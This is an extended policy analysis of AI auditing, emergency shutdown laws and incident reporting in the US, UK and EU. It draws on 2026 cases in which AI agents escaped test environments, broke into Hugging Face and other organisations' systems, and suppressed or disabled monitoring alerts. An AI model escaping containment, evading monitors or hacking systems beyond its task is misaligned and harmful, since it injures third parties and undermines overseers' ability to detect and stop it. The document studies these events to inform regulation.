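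The audit report must list its limits, including gaps in the auditor's access, as Casper and colleagues wanted. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require the auditor to publish it or send it to the state. The agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint against an auditor, but this is a poor substitute for giving the regulator a channel that the developer doesn't control.

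Industry groups opposed the 2025 version, and the Business Software Alliance argued that AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. It was right, but these gaps are also a reason to start developing the field. AB 1405 supplies some of the missing rules of conduct. It can do less about standards, since auditors must follow widely recognised ones only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

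### What the state's experts recommended

On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought forward the deadline for the designation criteria to 1 May 2027 and the opening of the register to the same year (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The order also directed the agency to convene experts to advise on changes to state law. One question for them was whether to require frontier developers to host a verification organisation in their laboratories, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

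The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the agency published on 18 November after consulting four outside experts. Under its proposals, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if they lost their independence or expertise. Regulators would receive the verifiers' unredacted findings. The report also proposes powers to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement.

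The report is more tentative about who should choose the verifier. It recommends only that California consider having state officials assign evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own auditors.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Official designation for expert verifiers | Law (SB 813), but verifiers choose whether to apply |
| Register and independence rules for auditors | Law (AB 1405), compulsory from 2029 |
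| Duty on developers to undergo independent verification | Recommendation |
| State licences for verifiers | Recommendation |
| Unredacted findings for regulators | Recommendation |
| State officials assign the evaluations | Recommendation to consider it |

These proposals would close most of the gaps in the two laws, but they need legislation, and Newsom is about to leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he did not mention verification in the same statement.

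The report suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This could work against the other proposals. If developers still chose their auditors and negotiated the scope of the work, the surcharge would give them another reason to buy a smaller audit. It would do less harm if the state decided how thorough each audit had to be.

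### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Companies in other industries have long paid their own inspectors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, firms that sold bonds could shop around for a favourable credit rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat that mistake. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool to fund the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

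Economists have tested something similar in a randomised experiment. The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories. Some stayed in the ordinary system, in which the factory chose and paid its auditor. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

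- they assigned the auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors in the ordinary system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. In response, the factories cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

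This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can corrupt an audit and that a regulator can reduce the problem. The researchers made the changes together, so we don't know how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. California's proposal to assign evaluations would copy only part of what worked in Gujarat.

Repeat measurements would be the hardest part of pollution monitoring to copy for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model would evade control. A regulator could still have a second group rerun a sample of the tests on a stored copy of the same model. It could also give evaluators a model with a planted flaw, as Anthropic did with four teams, and see who finds it. These checks would expose careless evaluators but wouldn't reveal a flaw that every evaluator's methods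 miss.

The shortage of evaluators also makes it harder to discipline them. If California had only three groups able to test for loss of control, revoking one licence would remove a third of the state's capacity for this testing. The groups would know this and worry less about losing their licences. The state would have to help more groups enter the field before it could credibly threaten to punish any of them.

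Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. But voluntary checks leave out any developer that declines, and developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline.

### Should private regulators compete?

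Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts California consulted, had made a broader case for private oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), written with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical skill and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write its own rules for its clients and monitor whether they complied. Governments would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

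A private regulator of this kind would do more than an auditor, because it would decide how its clients must behave. Regulators would compete to find cheaper or better ways to reach the government's goals. For example, one might test agents in simulation while another relied on limits built into the software, and the government could compare their clients' accident rates.

Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators could be captured, meaning that they come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. AI companies would pay these regulators and could switch to a more lenient one, so regulators might compete by being lax. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lax regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its licence. Clark's company would be a customer in this market, which is a reason to examine that answer closely.

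It works best for common, measurable harms. If a lax regulator's clients cause 300 accidents a year and a strict regulator's clients cause 30, the government will soon notice. It works less well for rare disasters. If a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance, the lax regulator still has about a 90% chance of a clean record after five years, compared with 99.5% for the strict one. The government could not tell them apart by results until a catastrophe had happened.

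To check the private regulators' work on loss of control, the government would therefore have to inspect their methods and rerun some of their tests. It would need many of the technical staff that Hadfield and Clark's scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

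## Can a government order a dangerous system to be switched off?

If a private regulator was lax and one of its clients caused a catastrophe, revoking the regulator's licence would not stop the AI system responsible. To stop the system, a government would need an emergency shutdown power, the legal authority to order that an AI system be limited or switched off. The press calls this a kill switch. Under the main proposals, an official would send the order to a company, and the company's staff would carry it out.

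The EU already has a slow version of this power. Politicians and officials in Washington, California and London have proposed faster ones.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company would have duties under the bill if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A start-up's first model might therefore escape the rules for a year, however dangerous it was. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap, because the bill would require the Secretary to update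 the definitions of covered systems and companies within 90 days and then every year.

The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to write rules that oblige each company to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the system from processing requests;
- cut off users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
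- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill doesn't guarantee that companies will have to make these measures possible. If a company had no way to disable a single capability, officials might have to choose between suspending the whole system and leaving it alone.

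The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
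- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its weights.

The last item is very broad because, unlike California's SB 53, the bill counts a loss of control even if nobody is hurt. A benefits agent that asked claimants for medical records nobody wanted it to collect could qualify if it ran on a large enough model. But the order would have to be proportionate, so a single request like this should not lead to a national shutdown.

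The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but that breach might not have triggered an order. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to outsiders. Anadolu Agency also doubts that the law would have applied. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that the agents were still pursuing the objective they were given in the test. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence about systems that escape from tests.

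A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where possible, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would then verify this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or other forensic review. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

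A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At $20 million a day, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. But a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in about $137 million a day, so if most of that came from one model, paying the fine might cost less than obeying. Such a company would probably worry more that the Attorney General could ask a court to step in.

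On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. The new Democratic majorities should help, but Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost control. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Moran's support suggests that some Republicans might agree, and Crowell & Moring see bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches.

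### California, Britain and the EU

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" before they began training a large model, but Newsom vetoed it. The shutdown would have stopped both training and use, but only of models and copies that the developer controlled. In September 2026, after the hacking incidents, Newsom asked state agencies how to require a kill switch, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

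The agencies proposed a shutdown power in the November report that also called for mandatory verification. Officials could order a model to stop if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, before any court review, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain a system themselves.

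This design has two advantages over the federal bill. California could act on an imminent threat, while the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait until an incident had occurred. California would also find out in advance whether the shutdown works. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes plans that companies would draw up with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The federal bill expressly requires verification only after an order, so a broken stop control might not be discovered until it was needed.

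In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the amendment would let a minister order a data centre or an AI system to shut down if it posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular emergency exercises, and take steps to prevent a repeat before they could restart. The government would give them as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the order in the High Court. Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the amendment. In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a separate shutdown power in the House of Lords, arguing that the government had no clear legal authority to order a shutdown.

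Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which is already law, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest American daily fine.

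But the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's request. The Commission may first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it must hear the developer before imposing a fine. National authorities, which deal with risky AI systems rather than the underlying models, can demand a withdrawal within at most 15 working days. These procedures suit a dispute over weak safeguards but would be little help against a cyberattack that lasted only a few days.

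| Design | Who receives the order | When officials could act | Tests before an emergency | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company that runs the system | After a covered incident | Not expressly required | Bill in committee |
| California report | The developer | On an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Regular independent tests | Recommendation |
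| Sobel's amendment (UK) | The data centre operator | On a catastrophic risk | Regular exercises | Proposed without government support |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The developer | When the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | Not expressly required | Law |

### How far would a national order reach?

On 11 September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), adding that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government said companies were responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to the work of its AI Security Institute. Officials were still considering whether the most serious risks needed further targeted measures.

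Suppose an AI agent is attacking the computer systems of British hospitals. The effect of a British order to switch it off would depend on where the agent is running.

| Where the agent runs | What a British order could do |
|---|---|
| In a British data centre | Stop it there, although whoever controls it could restart it abroad |
| On an American developer's servers, for a customer in Britain | Block the customer's access from Britain, which the customer may be able to evade |
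| On an American developer's servers, for a customer elsewhere | Very little, unless the developer or the US government helps |
| On privately owned computers, from downloaded weights | Stop the copies in Britain that officials can find |

The government is right about the last three rows. Blocking British users would not even protect British hospitals from an attacker abroad. But the government's argument is weak against a power over the first row. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, argued in a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly that the amendment would help if someone used British data centres for cyberattacks, or if a company was developing a dangerous system in Britain. In both cases the government could stop something that no other country has clear authority to stop. Clement-Jones and Sobel also asked for a power over particular systems in an emergency, which is much narrower than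 a power to turn off all AI.

It is harder to judge whether the power would be worth its cost, because every British data centre operator would have to pay for equipment and exercises, and in an emergency the dangerous frontier system may well be running in another country.

An American order would reach much further, because the developer can stop its model for every customer in the world. Something like this happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later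 that month. The US decision had therefore cut off users in Britain, which the British government could not have done to users in America.

California might have a similar reach, since several leading developers are based there. But a company would probably dispute in court whether one state may switch off a service that people in the other 49 use.

Even an American order has little effect on released weights. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a republished August interview, Congressman Ted Lieu argued that his bill was urgent because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking companies. A shutdown order suits these models best because normally only the developer and its cloud providers hold the weights. The bill would direct CISA to consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions, but changing a definition cannot recall weights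 that thousands of people have downloaded. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. If open-weight models become as capable as the closed models that worry Lieu, a shutdown order will no longer reach every system with those capabilities.

### Why a shutdown depends on detection

Several things have to happen before an order stops any harm. The times in this example are invented, but they are not especially pessimistic.

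| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Harm begins, and somebody notices it | 4 days |
| The company traces it to its model and reports it | 2 days |
| Officials decide that it meets the legal trigger | 1 day |
| Officials write and deliver the order | 3 hours |
| The company stops the system | 1 hour |

The harm lasts seven days and four hours, and the first two steps account for 84% of that time. Noticing the harm in two days instead of four would shorten it by 48 hours, while having the company stop the system instantly would shorten it by one hour.

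Faster detection has an even larger advantage over an instant stop if the harm grows. Suppose the system copies itself and the number of copies doubles every day. There would be about 144 copies by the end of the timeline, compared with 140 if the stop were instant and 36 if detection took two days. Some copies may be on servers that the developer doesn't control, where the order would not stop them.

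Reporting deadlines matter for the same reason. The federal bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the company in the example used all 15, the harm would last more than 20 days unless the company acted on its own or officials found out another way. SB 53 already sets a 15-day limit, with 24 hours for urgent cases, according to the National Law Review. California's report would shorten the normal limit to 48 hours, which might do more for public safety than a faster way to stop the system. But a deadline has no effect until the company knows about the incident. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible.

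Officials must also work out which system to stop. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of each other. Giella reports that the Trump administration investigated and said the incidents were not linked. If a single AI system had caused them, officials would have had to establish that, then identify the model and the company running it, before they could write an order.

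A government order will always be too slow for some emergencies. An agent that deletes a hospital's records in ten minutes will have finished before CISA can respond. Only the company can react in time, with automatic limits and its own monitoring, so requiring companies to maintain a working shutdown capability may be more valuable than having the power to order its use. The government would need that power mainly when a company refuses to stop its model or doesn't believe anything is wrong.

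### The cost of a mistaken order

Switching off a widely used model would hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. A hospital that uses the model to draft letters could manage for a few days, but one that relies on it to watch for signs of sepsis would need to put nurses back on the task immediately, and it might not have enough of them. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses.

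The federal bill requires CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backups, but it doesn't require hospitals or utilities to have a fallback. An earlier version of the same model may not be a safe replacement, since it may have the same fault. If a minister used Sobel's amendment to shut down a whole data centre because it hosted one dangerous agent, the damage could be wider, since the same building may also host a hospital's patient records.

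Officials should accept that they will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a one-day shutdown costs users $50 million, and failing to act in a real emergency costs $1 billion. If the shutdown would prevent the whole loss, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 5%. But if officials always acted at exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 orders would be unnecessary. If slowing the model down would work just as well and cost only $5 million, it would be justified at a chance of 0.5%. Cheap, reversible measures therefore let a government act earlier, on weaker evidence.

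The American proposals require stronger evidence than this. Under the federal bill, an incident must already have occurred, and California's officials would need compelling evidence. These thresholds would protect companies and their customers from many false alarms, but officials would have to let some real emergencies develop while they gathered proof. Setting a lower threshold for slowing a system than for shutting it down would reduce this problem.

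A government order aimed at one group of users may end up affecting everyone. In June, the government restricted one group's access to Anthropic's models, and the company suspended them for everyone because it could not tell that group apart from other users. Regular exercises would reveal such limits before an emergency, so officials could choose a measure the company can carry out.

A government could also abuse the power, for example by shutting down the model of a company that had criticised the president or refused a military contract. The federal bill offers limited protection against this. The Secretary who issued the order would rule on the first appeal, and the order would have no expiry date. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline, and information submitted by companies would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Judges could eventually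 overturn the order, but by then the company's customers might have moved to a rival.

California's proposal is better on this point, because officials would have to lift an order once the danger had passed. Lawmakers could go further and make every order expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Officials could still act at once in an emergency, but they would have to show a court their evidence to keep the order in force.

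## Are the rules enforced, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

Officials need evidence that a system has gone wrong before they can defend a shutdown order in court. In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computer systems, and officials often found out late and from the company responsible. Companies had missed or misread early signs. California's reporting law did not cover what had happened, and a reporting deadline starts only once a company knows it has something to report.

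### Who knew what, and when?

The table shows how long the news took to get out in four cases.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When it told the authorities or those affected | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 19 July | 20 July (Hugging Face) | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
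| An OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | 10 September (Australian government) | By mid-November at the latest |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| A test of Google's Gemini | May | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September |

The Australian government waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare portal. The public waited at least three months to hear about Google's test and the earliest of Anthropic's breaches. But judging whether a company reported promptly requires knowing when it found out, and that date is missing in three of the four cases.

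The Hugging Face case is the best documented, partly because Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and had already reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI took roughly ten days to tell the company. By OpenAI's own dates, it took nine days from the start of the breach.

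OpenAI had earlier hints. According to its technical report on the incident, around 26 May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made some fixes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the public internet.

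OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of these events at the time, and accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The signals are easier to connect in hindsight, and OpenAI has found no evidence that some of the activity in May was related to the July attack. But the July discovery was serious enough by itself to justify a pause longer than two days.

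California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in the state Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead says that the company's staff detected suspicious activity on 19 July and then contacted Hugging Face.

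The outside review cannot settle the matter. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July. The reviewers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had handled the incident. Their findings about the agents' behaviour may still be sound, but the evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew in May and June comes largely from OpenAI itself.

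Other incidents may never have become public. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September, according to Mission Local. As of July, only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed containment failures, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED warned that other companies might have had incidents they did not disclose. Meta and Google have since acknowledged incidents of their own.

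### Why did California's deadline not apply?

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on the legal site CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Neither deadline applied to the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. It had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

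A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible for ordinary incidents such as a stolen password, but in this case a developer's own models had left its control and broken into another company. If the state wants early evidence about loss of control, it needs reports of such cases before one causes a death.

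The public would not have learned anything from a report to the state either, because developers send these reports to officials in confidence. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose that they have lost people's data. So if an AI agent attacks a company, that company may have to inform the public even though the agent's developer does not.

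Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. Since the Code lists cybersecurity breaches, the attack on Hugging Face fits its categories much better than California's. However, OpenAI reported that an internal research model, which it never intended to release, carried out most of the attack. A developer could argue that a law about models on the European market does not apply to such a model.

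In November, Governor Newsom's experts proposed cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. That change alone would not have helped, because OpenAI would still have had nothing to report under the current definition of a reportable incident. The experts' proposal to expand incident reporting matters more. According to CalMatters, they would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company has decided not to count.

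Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required a yearly outside audit. The audit would probably have missed events that unfolded over two months, but an auditor might have asked beforehand who had the authority to stop a test after an alert. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the yearly review it requires covers only who the law applies to.

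### What a discovery clock leaves out

A legal deadline limits how long a company can take to report an incident after noticing it, but not how long it takes to notice. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack that began on 11 July. It told the victim one day later, so a 48-hour deadline would not have saved any time.

In the Medicare case, the Australian government waited 84 days to be told, but an outsider can infer little from that total about how quickly OpenAI reported the access after discovering it. If OpenAI discovered the access on 8 September, it told the government within 48 hours and would have met even the strictest deadline under discussion. If it discovered the access on 20 June, it would have missed that deadline by 80 days.

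The date of discovery is also debatable. For each of OpenAI's warning signs, the next table shows when a report would have been due if that sign had counted as the discovery of a reportable incident. The five-day column uses the Code's reporting deadline for a cybersecurity breach.

| Possible date of discovery | What OpenAI knew | Due in 48 hours | Due in 5 days | Due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
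| About 26 May | Agents were using the internet without permission | 28 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had raised an alert | 29 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents controlled an internal system | 7 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | There was suspicious activity, linked to Hugging Face the next day | 21 July | 24 July | 3 August |

A short reporting deadline could have made a difference, because officials would have received a report on 5 July, the day OpenAI restarted its tests and four days before the breach of Hugging Face began. They might have done nothing with it, but they could have asked why the tests were starting again. With a 15-day limit, the report would have arrived a week after the attack ended. The Code's deadline runs only from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident, so OpenAI could reasonably have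 counted from 20 July, when it made the connection.

A reporting deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that reviews its agents' activity every hour will find more incidents, and so have more to report, than one that reviews it every three months. Monitoring can also fail when a company acts in good faith. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that does this can delay its developer's discovery of an incident, and therefore the reporting deadline.

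US health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI developers. Regulators and courts would then have to decide how closely a diligent developer watches its agents, which would be hard at first because the industry has no settled practice. A simpler addition would be to require developers to state in every report when the incident began, when the first alert came and when a person acted on it. Regulators could then compare how long different developers take to notice incidents.

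OpenAI itself has asked California to use SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would address the time before an incident is detected, which a shorter reporting deadline cannot. But OpenAI's wording is narrow. KQED reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proposed requirement might not have covered that escape if nobody's confidential information was at risk.

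### What legal consequences have followed?

California opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

The state brings two claims, both under general laws much older than SB 53. The first is that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests its models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, which in California law means something harmful to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'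 Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties, but no court has ruled on either claim.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, but the public had heard of only a handful. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

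OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to the detailed reports it had published. Other developers' incidents don't excuse OpenAI's, but if a developer admits to 80 incidents and the state uses that number against it, other developers have a reason to count less carefully and disclose less.

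Aviation regulators have tried to remove the incentive to hide violations. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty for incidents that a developer reports promptly and in full, but not for those that somebody else uncovers.

Criminal law is hard to apply here because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on intent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state would likely have broken that law if it had done the same thing deliberately. But nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. Prosecutors have no human hacker to charge, so the legal question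 is how careful OpenAI was.

US federal authorities have asked questions but have not announced a penalty. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail", according to Mission Local. A hearing in Australia examined the Medicare portal, and the EU has issued its first binding requests for information under the AI Act.

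California may also have a simpler case that it has not brought. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have violated SB 53. The group says that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The attorney general would need no technical expertise to check whether a promised document exists. OpenAI may have an answer, such as having published the assessments in another form. But if the state doesn't check a claim this simple, developers will have little reason to expect it to pursue harder ones.

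### Would the fines deter a developer?

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A developer with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in that amount about every eight minutes. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running above that annual rate, but no auditor has confirmed the figure.

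| Penalty | Amount | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of California's unfair competition law, for both named defendants | $5,000 | About 2.4 seconds |
| One violation of SB 53, at the maximum | $1 million | About 8 minutes |
| EU fine at 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | About 11 days |

A fine deters a company if the amount multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the developer could avoid losing a tenth of a week's revenue, or $125 million, by skipping that week's safety testing. Under SB 53, skipping the tests would be profitable even if a fine were certain, unless the state could prove more than 125 separate violations. Under the EU's rules, it would stop being profitable once the chance of the maximum fine rose above 6.4%.

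Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. If the European Commission fined the company a tenth of the maximum, $195 million, the chance of a fine would have to be above 64% to deter it. The deterrent effect of EU fines therefore depends heavily on how often the Commission catches violations and how severely it punishes them, and it has little record of either so far.

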